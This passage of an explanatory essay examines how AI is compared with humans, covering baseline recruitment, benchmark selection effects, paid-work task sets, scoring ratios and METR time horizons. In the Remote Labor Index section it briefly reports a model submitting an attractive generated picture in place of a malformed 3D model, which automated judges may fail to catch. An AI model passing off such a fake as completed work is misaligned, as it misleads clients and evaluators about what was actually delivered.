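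For some purposes, the untrained adult is the right comparison. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer and has to answer an eviction notice will choose between a chatbot and their own guess. The tenant needs to know whether the AI does better than someone who never studied law, and how badly it goes wrong when it does worse. That comparison doesn't help a law firm choosing between software and a junior associate, because the firm wouldn't hire someone without legal training for the job.

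How hard it is to outperform most people also depends on how much practice they have had at the skill. Most adults have had no training in law or Hungarian, so an AI with modest ability can beat most of them. But the median adult is already an expert at following a conversation or finding their way around a kitchen, after decades of practice, so an AI that reaches the same percentile on these tasks has done something far more impressive.

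### How researchers recruit their human baselines

Bar exam percentiles are at least based on thousands of people who wanted to pass. Most AI benchmarks have no existing test-takers, so their designers have to recruit people, and the human baseline depends on whom they recruit.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional medicine, has two very different human baselines. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published it in 2020, reported that workers hired through an online crowdsourcing site answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If the crowd workers either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew only about 13% of the answers, since guessing on the other 87% would bring their score to roughly 34.5%. An AI that scored 60% would do far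 better than the crowd workers but still fall well short of the experts.

The expert figure is also an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores for subjects taken from real exams with published results, and made an educated guess for the rest. The estimate describes an imaginary panel with a strong candidate for each of the 57 subjects. No one is an expert in all of them, so an AI could outscore every human on the whole test and still fall short of 89.8%.

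Low motivation can make even experts a weak comparison. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, re-examined data from a study that compared ChatGPT with physicians answering 195 medical questions on the discussion site Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good and 45% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 22% and 5% of the physicians' answers. Collins noticed that the physicians' answers averaged only 52 words, against ChatGPT's 211. One physician told a worried user that it didn't sound like cancer and that they should stop googling. Presumably few physicians would answer a patient in their own surgery like that.

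Collins points out that benchmarks compare AI with the human performance we actually get, while arguments about replacing doctors tend to imagine an excellent physician with a good bedside manner. He doesn't conclude that the comparison is unfair to people. For someone who would otherwise post on Reddit, the answers people get there are the relevant comparison, but it would be a mistake to generalize this result to physicians as a whole.

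Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried much harder to find strong, motivated people for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In 2025 it brought about forty people to a competition at MIT. Each had either an exceptional record as a mathematics undergraduate or expertise in a subject, such as a PhD. The eight teams of four or five had four and a half hours for 23 problems, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. Each participant outside the winning teams got $150, and the best team got $1,000.

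The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, with scores from 13% to 26%. Together they solved about 35%, counting any problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22%, or five problems out of 23. It beat the average team by less than one problem, and every problem it solved was also solved by at least one team.

Epoch called its baseline ambiguous. The average is probably too low, because none of the eight teams had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. The combined score is probably too high, because the people got eight attempts at each problem and the model got one. Epoch therefore put the human level on the competition problems at about 20–30%. The competition also drew 70% of its problems from the research-level tier, compared with 40% in the full benchmark, and reweighting the results to match the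 full benchmark raises all the scores.

| How the score is calculated | Human teams | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, competition problems | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by any team, competition problems | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, reweighted to the full benchmark | about 30% | about 37% |
| Solved by any team, reweighted to the full benchmark | 52% | about 37% |

Epoch took 30–50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark but had doubts about the reweighting. When it tested o4-mini on the full benchmark, the model scored 19%, about half the 37% that the reweighting predicts, possibly because the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy for their tier. If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the teams' 30% and 52% would shrink to about 15% and 27%. This correction is very rough, since a problem can be easy for a model and hard for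 people, but it shows that the human baseline is very uncertain.

Epoch wanted to compare reasoning, so it chose competition problems that needed little background or suited the participants' expertise, which favoured the humans. It thought AI was very likely already ahead on the full benchmark, which covers more fields than anyone can master. But people would probably have gained more than the model from extra time. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes on each problem.

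Epoch expected AI to clearly pass 30–50% by the end of 2025, and AI has since gone far beyond that. Astra's 98% was on Tier 4, a harder problem set that Epoch added after the competition and now considers saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Whether the human baseline was 15% or 52% hardly matters any more, because the choice only changes the verdict when the AI's score falls between them. Astra's exact percentile among humans is still unknown, though, because the MIT teams never attempted the Tier 4 problems. They would presumably have scored lower on them, but mathematicians with months to spend and access to the right specialists might have done much better.

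FrontierMath's baseline looks messy partly because Epoch described it so fully. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that most readers don't get enough information to judge such comparisons. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 published baselines. They conclude that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI robustly, even though developers often use them to claim that a model is "super-human".

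The review makes the claims of superhuman performance hard to rely on, but it doesn't show that they are false, because a baseline can fail a checklist and still be accurate. If a paper doesn't report who the people in its baseline were, readers can't tell whether the model outperformed specialists doing their best or tired crowd workers paid per question.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems on chemistry and biology, gives an idea of what an adequate description would contain. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, which resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of reference. OpenAI's claim about the bar exam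 would have fallen short on the most basic of these items, because "test takers" identified neither the sitting nor the share of repeaters. Specifying that they sat the exam in February would have alerted readers who knew the exam.

### People with AI tools

Even a well-described group's abilities change over time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, point out in *From AGI to ASI* that technology, education and textbooks make people more capable, so any definition of AI relative to human performance sets a standard that changes. Their extreme case is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far above human level across virtually all tasks. If people may use any tool they can build, they could match ASI on every task by first building ASI and then asking it for the answer.

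Even with ordinary chatbots, whether AI outperforms people can depend on whether those people use AI themselves. Suppose a person working alone answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and an AI answers 75. The person then reviews the AI's answers, correcting 10 of its 25 mistakes and spoiling 5 of its 75 right answers, for a combined score of 80. The AI outperforms the person working alone but not the person using AI, and a forecast that AI will outperform "people" could mean either comparison.

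People with AI tools don't always beat the AI, however. If a person copies every answer, they score 75, the same as the AI. If they correct 5 mistakes but spoil 10 right answers, they score 70, which is more than the person would score alone but less than the AI would. So an AI can outperform people who have full access to it only when they spoil more of its answers than they correct, and a forecast that compares AI with such people is about whether human judgement still improves on the AI's answers.

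Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as an AI that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because the bar could be very high if people assisted by AI remain useful for a long time. The definition could also mislead readers into thinking people had become obsolete, when people would still have to direct the AI towards results they find worthwhile.

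They prefer to tie the comparison to a fixed date. They define human-level AI as roughly at the median of individual people today. To count as superintelligent, an AI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI first, and it keeps the standard from rising as tools improve. Nobody could run this comparison, but a forecaster can apply the idea on a smaller scale by writing "better than most accountants working with the software they had in 2020".

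Dating the comparison group is useful even where no tools are involved, because the group's ability can change. Katz and Bommarito defended their percentile partly by arguing that bar candidates had become weaker since the pandemic. If that is true, GPT-4's percentile would have risen without it answering any more questions correctly, and would fall again if teaching later recovered.

AI tools also make new human baselines harder to collect. Epoch could watch its forty participants in a room at MIT and forbid them to use chatbots. A researcher who pays anonymous workers online has far less control, and workers paid by the question can earn more per hour by pasting each one into a chatbot. The resulting baseline would partly measure AI and would be too high for a comparison with people working alone. Older baselines such as MMLU's don't have this problem, but they are now several years old.

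## The task set: what is included and how it is weighted

After deciding which people to compare AI with, a forecaster still has to choose the tasks, and no complete list exists. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* points out that AI researchers talk about systems that can do everything people do, but that hardly anyone has tried to describe what that includes.

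Even a complete list of tasks wouldn't show whether AI does most work better than people, because tasks have no natural size. Bookkeeping can be counted as one task or fifty. Suppose a care home divides its work into eight kinds of paperwork and four kinds of hands-on care, and an AI beats the staff at all of the paperwork and none of the care. The AI is then better at 67% of the tasks. If paperwork takes up 20% of the staff's hours, the AI is better at only 20% of the work measured by time. If an hour of paperwork also costs twice as much as an hour of care, that share is 33% measured by wages. All three weightings are reasonable, but the AI does "most" of the work better only when every task counts equally.

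Researchers mostly get their tasks from exams, from searches for things AI can't do, or from the labour market. Exams are the easiest to use because they come with answer keys and often with past results. But examiners write them to rank people, so they leave out abilities that every candidate has. A bar exam, for example, doesn't test whether a candidate can find the courtroom or notice that a client is upset. Examiners can assume that people have these abilities, but nobody can assume that an AI does. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, argues in a chapter for the OECD that tests made for people can't be used directly to measure AI's abilities.

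Tasks chosen because AI fails at them have the opposite bias. GAIA, for example, is a set of questions designed to be simple for people and hard for AI. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, according to the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). A gap like this shows that AI had a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are, because the designers chose questions that would expose them.

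Sampling tasks by economic value provides a justification for how much weight each one gets. However, the weights depend on prices, so raising one's own children gets no weight, even though the same work does when a paid nanny does it.

### When the average human outranks the experts

The choice of tasks can even reverse the order of groups of people. The clearest example builds on a statistical scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one line. The scale was built to compare AI models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's summary of the work, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, says it covers about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and calls the assumption that one number can describe a model's capabilities over-simplified.

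The numbers on this scale have no obvious meaning. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) tries to give them one by adding groups of people to the database as if they were models, using scores from published studies. The table shows the result for 30 mostly technical and scientific benchmarks.

| Group | Scores behind the estimate | Estimated capability |
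|---|---|---|
| Average human | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA (school science) | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), 40% on MATH (competition problems), 72.4% on OSWorld (operating a computer), 96.8% on GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance (professional finance) | 2.97 |
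| Top performer | 90% on MATH, 90% on GeoBench (working out where a photograph was taken) | 4.53 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same estimated capability as the domain experts, 2.54, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the database, was estimated at 2.81. The lab used the trend among leading models to estimate that AI passed the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. It projected that AI would pass the top performer around October 2027.

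When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, the average human scored higher than both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. The eight extra benchmarks included ARC-AGI and several common-sense tests, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Most of the eight were easy for people and historically hard for AI.

For example, in a simplified version of the scale, a test-taker with capability C has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(D − C)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, so someone whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If AI models with a capability of 1 score 50% on a science exam and 27% on a set of puzzles, the exam has a difficulty of 1 and the puzzles have a difficulty of 2. This is true even if every child finds the puzzles easy, because only AI scores were used to set the difficulties.

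Now suppose researchers give the puzzles to crowd workers, who score 90%, and the exam to experts, who score 80%. Nobody gives the experts the puzzles, since they would obviously do well, or the crowd workers the exam, since they would obviously do badly. The formula converts the crowd workers' 90% on the "hard" puzzles into a capability of 4.2 and the experts' 80% on the "easy" exam into 2.4.

| Group | Puzzles (difficulty 2) | Science exam (difficulty 1) | Estimated capability |
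|---|---|---|---|
| Average people, as tested | 90% | no score | 4.2 |
| Experts, as tested | no score | 80% | 2.4 |
| Experts, with the gap filled | 99% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Average people, with the gap filled | 90% | 30% | 2.2 |

The last two rows average the capabilities implied by the two scores, which is cruder than the lab's method. Filling the experts' gap puts experts just ahead of average people, and filling the other gap as well gives them a large lead.

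The lab tried the first of these repairs on its real data. Wherever average people had scored above 90% on a benchmark, it gave generalists and experts an invented score of 100%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right. The lab had no scores for average people on the hard benchmarks, and it suspected that this missing data was the reason.

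The upside-down result arises from the combination of two causes. Not everyone took every test, and some tests that are hard for AI are easier for people. If everyone had taken every test, experts who did at least as well as average people on each one would rank at least as high overall, whatever the tasks. If the tests that are hard for AI were also hard for people, the crowd workers' high scores on them would be impressive. The lab's main analysis removes the second cause by dropping the eight benchmarks. This is sensible, but the expected order then appears partly because the lab kept benchmarks on which the order of difficulty was roughly the same for people and AI.

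The estimates rest on very little data. The average human's position on the scale depends on two scores, or three if it includes a trivia test that the lab removed but still lists in its table. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a score any of them achieved. The 90% and 40% on MATH come from one gold medallist and one doctoral student. Both took problems of all levels, but the lab entered their results as scores on the hardest level. In effect, the "top performer" whom the lab expects AI to pass in October 2027 combines this medallist with the best player of a geography game. The lab's range for that date, May 2027 to March 2028, does not account for uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale.

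A commenter objected that the headline claims are clearly false in some sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The commenter argued that the group names obscure a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that the post had already warned against concluding that AI could replace experts, but that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than the leading models.

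Domenech is right about the tests, and the commenter has a good point about the names. Someone ranked as an average human on MMLU and school science tests is average at answering exam questions, and "crowd workers on two academic tests" would have been a less exciting but more accurate label. Employment isn't a reliable test of ability either, since employers also pay people to be physically present and to take responsibility when something goes wrong.

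### Questions selected by how people did on them

Designers sometimes choose questions based on how people answered them, which changes the human baseline even if the people stay the same. One example is GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. By the usual account, a question entered its Diamond subset if specialists in the field answered it correctly and most of the three PhD-level people from other fields who tried it got it wrong. The aim was to find questions that demand real expertise, but this rule also ensures that those non-experts score low.

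This rule can lower people's scores below chance. Suppose three people guess blindly on 64 four-option questions. On average, nobody is right on 27 of them, exactly one person is right on another 27, and at least two are right on the other 10. Keeping only the questions that at least two people got wrong leaves 54, with 27 correct answers out of 162. The guessers' average score falls from 25% to 17% solely because of which questions were kept.

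The published scores fit this explanation fairly well. People with PhD-level training in other fields scored 43% in biology and 31% in chemistry on GPQA Main, a larger set of the questions, but only 22% in both subjects on Diamond. If all questions in a subject were equally hard and people's errors were independent, the rule would lower 43% to about 23% and 31% to about 19%. Tempting wrong answers may also lower the scores, but they aren't needed to explain a result below chance. A new group of non-experts would probably score somewhat above 22%, which suggests that the skilled generalist belongs a little higher on the lab's scale.

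Selection should raise the experts' score for the same reason. The specialists who checked the questions scored 81.2% on Diamond, so the selection rule must have allowed some of their mistakes. A separate group of PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. The groups may also have differed in ability or effort, but we would expect a lower score from people whose answers played no part in the selection. An AI scoring 75% would have beaten the second group but not the first. The best model now scores 94.6%, which is higher than both.

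The two-solver rule for ARC-AGI-2 favours people instead. A puzzle passed if at least two of its roughly nine or ten testers solved at least part of it within two attempts. This guarantees that every puzzle is humanly possible, but not that most people can solve it. If one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of nine testers do so is 1 − (8/9)^9 − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)^8, or about 26%. Among such puzzles that pass, the testers' average success rate is also about 26%, more than twice the true rate of 11%, because the rule excludes puzzles that fewer than two testers happened to solve.

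How much this matters depends on how many very hard puzzles ARC Prize tried. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a chart in the technical report that more than 300 candidate puzzles failed the rule, so some of those that passed probably did so by luck. The payment scheme may have had the opposite effect. Testers earned $5 for each solution and had 90 minutes, so they could make more money by abandoning hard puzzles than by persisting.

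The public leaderboard nevertheless listed the human score as 100%, because at least two people had solved each puzzle. The same post calculates that an average of 4.8 of the nine or ten testers solved each puzzle in the set used to score AI systems, so the average tester scored 53% or less. ARC Prize's website gives 60% for the average person but doesn't make clear which puzzles that figure covers. The technical report gives another figure, 75%, which seems to be based mostly on results from an easier training set.

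These baselines lead to opposite conclusions. Margondai and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 as a lasting human advantage, since the best verified commercial systems were still far below the human baseline at the end of 2025. The LessWrong post announces that AI has passed the human baseline, citing 52.9% for GPT-5.2 and a higher score for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. Both systems were far below the 100% baseline but had roughly matched or passed the average tester. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%, above every estimate for the average person but still below 100%.

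### Two samples of paid work

Economic task sets are meant to avoid these problems by using tasks based on paid work. But two of the best known, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, give such different results that a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge the other's results.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its work, after weighting, could be done on a computer. An AI model was used to classify tasks as digital or not. The final list has 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

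Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. A typical task asks for a document, such as a price quotation in a spreadsheet or a report on an insurance claim, and takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The headline results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI publishes, five per occupation. Wages determine which occupations are included, but each included occupation counts equally, whatever its size.

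When GDPval came out, experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so OpenAI is unlikely to have designed the test to favor its own products. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Newer models have probably passed that.

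*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them real jobs that freelancers had already completed on Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and music. They took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

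At launch, the best AI system passed on only 2.5% of the projects. In a sample of about 400 evaluations, 46% of the AI results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher pass rates from July 2026, with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5).

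Part of this rise comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham say the first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Systems in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements, so better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise.

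GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval comparisons but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, although it ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval. Neither benchmark measures how common its kind of work is. If these scores are right for the two kinds of work, the model would match or beat professionals more than half the time overall only if GDPval's kind made up more than about 69% of the work (0.69 × 71% + 0.31 × 2.5% is about 50%).

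Most of the gap seems to come from the content of the tasks. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit models trained on text. It leaves out physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software and jobs that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. It also puts all the necessary context in the instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context.

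Some of the Remote Labor Index's exclusions probably lowered the AI's score. Evaluators inspect the work in a web viewer, so the designers dropped categories with little to look at, such as back-end software development. Coding is one of the things current AI does best. They also excluded tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams, which might have lowered the AI's score if included. Of Upwork's 64 categories of work, 43 met the criteria and 23 appear in the final set, which leans towards images, sound and video.

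The type of work is a better explanation than project length for the difference between the two benchmarks, though the evidence doesn't rule out an effect of length. Brand and Burnham partly attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to its longer projects. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

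The standard of acceptance may matter too. GDPval's judges choose the better of two pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. A client also has to be able to use the files. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. The center suspects that such judges can't operate the software well enough to catch fakes like the bathroom picture.

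Weights can also change which model ranks higher within one benchmark. In the Remote Labor Index's launch results, xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. But GPT-5 ranked higher by value, because its projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858, out of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 completed about five projects and GPT-5 about four, which is far too few to say which model was better.

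Other economic task sets fall between these two. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the best model scored 30% in February 2026. Its designers used AI to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests long professional workflows in 55 sub-industries, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard with a pass rate of 45.9%.

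### How uneven AI's abilities are

The task set matters this much because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. On the Remote Labor Index, AI can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly. Margondai and colleagues collect similar contrasts from other research. AI passed expert baselines on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, within about a year of its release, while robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 survey of the field. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. That comparison used older systems, and current ones can work on much longer tasks.

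In August 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaced its single scale with four. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) puts the leading models above every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles, the models were probably better than average people but worse than experts. GPT-6 Astra came out a few days later, so the models may have improved on the puzzles since then.

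The human groups are in the expected order on all four scales because the lab built that order into the model. It had to do this because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without extra assumptions the calculation kept settling on different answers. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

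People score higher than AI on the fourth scale, which covers older question-answering tests. The lab doesn't believe this result. The tests that define the scale were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and nobody has since tried them on a leading model. Many of those older models already scored around 90%.

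## Scoring rules and statements that AI is several times better

Suppose an AI and a group of people take the same test, and everyone agrees that these are the right people and the right questions. The AI gets 90% of the answers right and the people get 80%. There are then at least three correct figures for how good the AI is compared with the people. It is 1.125 times as good by right answers (90/80), twice as good by errors (20/10), and 2.25 times as good by the odds of a right answer, which are 9 to 1 for the AI and 4 to 1 for the people.

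| AI's score | People's score | Factor by right answers | Factor by errors | Factor by odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1.009 | 10 | 10.1 |

Counting errors gives a larger factor than counting right answers on easy tests, and a smaller one on very hard tests. The odds factor is the product of the other two, so it is the largest of the three whenever the AI is ahead.

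The right scoring rule depends on what the answers are for. If someone has to spend an hour correcting each mistake, the number of errors matters most. Suppose instead that a job consists of 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time and people do so 80% of the time, and if mistakes are independent and nobody notices one in time to fix it, the AI finishes 0.9^20 of its jobs, or about 12%, and people finish 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. By that measure, the AI is more than ten times as good.

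### What a factor needs

"N times better" is meaningful when the scale, such as the number of errors, has a unit that matters to the reader and a true zero, where there is none of the thing being measured. The Celsius scale has no true zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50).

Chess ratings have the same problem. The best programs are rated about 3,700 and the best human player about 2,840. Dividing one by the other suggests that the program is 1.3 times as good, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that factor to 1.2 without changing how well anyone plays. Expected results depend only on the difference between ratings. With a lead of 860 rating points, the program should score about 99% against the best human player, although programs and people are rated in separate pools, so their ratings are only roughly comparable.

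A test percentage has a true zero as a measure of right answers, but not as a measure of knowledge. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing. If we subtract that from both scores in the first example, the AI leads 65 to 55, which is about 1.18 times as high.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability doesn't even have a good interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model, but says that a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, "twice as capable" has no clear meaning, though "half as many errors on this test" still does.

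### Human-normalised scores

Researchers who tested AI on video games needed to compare scores that had no common unit. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. One game might award 30 points for good play and another 17,000, so they rescaled each result with a formula that became standard:

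human-normalised score = (AI's score − low score) / (human baseline − low score)

The low score came from pressing buttons at random, and the human baseline came from a professional games tester. A result of 0 equals random play, and 1 (or 100%) equals the tester's performance. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games.

The formula can give very large factors when the human baseline is close to the low score. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257, the human tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. DQN scored about 2.5 times as many points as the tester, but its human-normalised score was about 25 because the tester had barely beaten random play.

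Choosing a different human as the baseline changes the result just as much. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a human-normalised score of about 13, or thirteen times human level. But the best human players have reached the game's maximum of 864, and with that as the baseline, DQN's score falls to about 0.46.

### Averaging the ratios

Suppose an AI is 100 times as good as people on one task and half as good on three others. The mean of these four ratios is about 25, so the AI looks about 25 times as good as people. The median is 0.5, so it looks half as good. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is about 1.9.

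The ordinary mean of ratios also depends on whether the AI's score is divided by people's score or the reverse. If an AI scores twice as high as people on one task and half as high on another, its average ratio to people is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. But people's ratios to the AI are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so by this measure each is 25% better than the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both directions.

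The geometric mean doesn't always measure what a reader cares about, though. Suppose the four ratios above are speeds, and each task takes a person one hour. The AI needs 0.01 hours for the first task and two hours for each of the others, for a total of 6.01 hours, while the person needs four. The AI is only about 0.67 times as fast at the whole job, which none of the three averages shows. When the ratios compare a real quantity such as time, it is better to add up the hours for each and then divide the person's total by the AI's.

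In Atari research, a high mean score can hide games on which a program falls short of the human baseline. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first Atari-playing program to beat that baseline on all 57 games of a larger set, with a mean human-normalised score of about 4,800%. An earlier program, MuZero, had a mean of about 5,700% because huge scores on other games more than made up for the six on which it fell short. If every score above 100% counts as 100%, Agent57 gets 100% and MuZero about 90%. This cap suits the question of whether a program reaches human level on every game, but it discards all information about how far above that level the program is.

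### Charts with a human line

Many charts divide every AI score by the human baseline, so that human performance sits at 100%. The highest score an AI can reach on such a chart depends on how well the people did. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, a perfect score is about 290% of the crowd workers' 34.5% but only 111% of the estimated expert score of 89.8%. A curve may flatten just above the human line because the AI already answers almost every question correctly, even if AI is still improving.

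Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result on each benchmark at −100. Adding 100 to every value gives a human-normalised score in per cent, with the first AI result as the baseline instead of random play.

On this scale, the height of a curve above the human line depends partly on how good AI was when the benchmark appeared. Suppose people score 90 on two tests, and the first AI to take them scored 40 on one and 85 on the other. A new AI that scores 95 on both would be plotted at +10 on the first test and +100 on the second, even though it beats people by five marks on each. The chart, whose data end in 2023, can show when AI passed a particular human baseline, but not on which test AI is furthest ahead.

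### Time horizons

Working time is a more promising scale because it has a true zero and people already pay for it by the hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to describe the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

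METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

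A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### The success rate

METR also publishes 80% horizons, and the choice can change which AI is ahead. Write the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/b). An AI with h = 4 hours and b = 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while one with h = 2 hours and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The first AI is twice as good at 50% and half as good at 80%. (These numbers are invented. METR finds that the two horizons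 have followed very similar trends.)

Neither success rate marks the point where AI equals a person, because the professionals also failed some tasks, and METR leaves those attempts out of its average times. An AI that succeeds half the time at a certain kind of two-hour task is as good as the professionals if half of them fail at it, but much worse than them if nearly all of them succeed.

#### Whose time

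METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project when they start a task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks an expert doing equivalent work in their own job would probably take less time. Suppose a freelancer needs three hours for a repair that the software's regular maintainer finishes in one. If that ratio holds for every task, an AI with a three-hour horizon based on freelancers' times has only a one-hour horizon based on maintainers' times.

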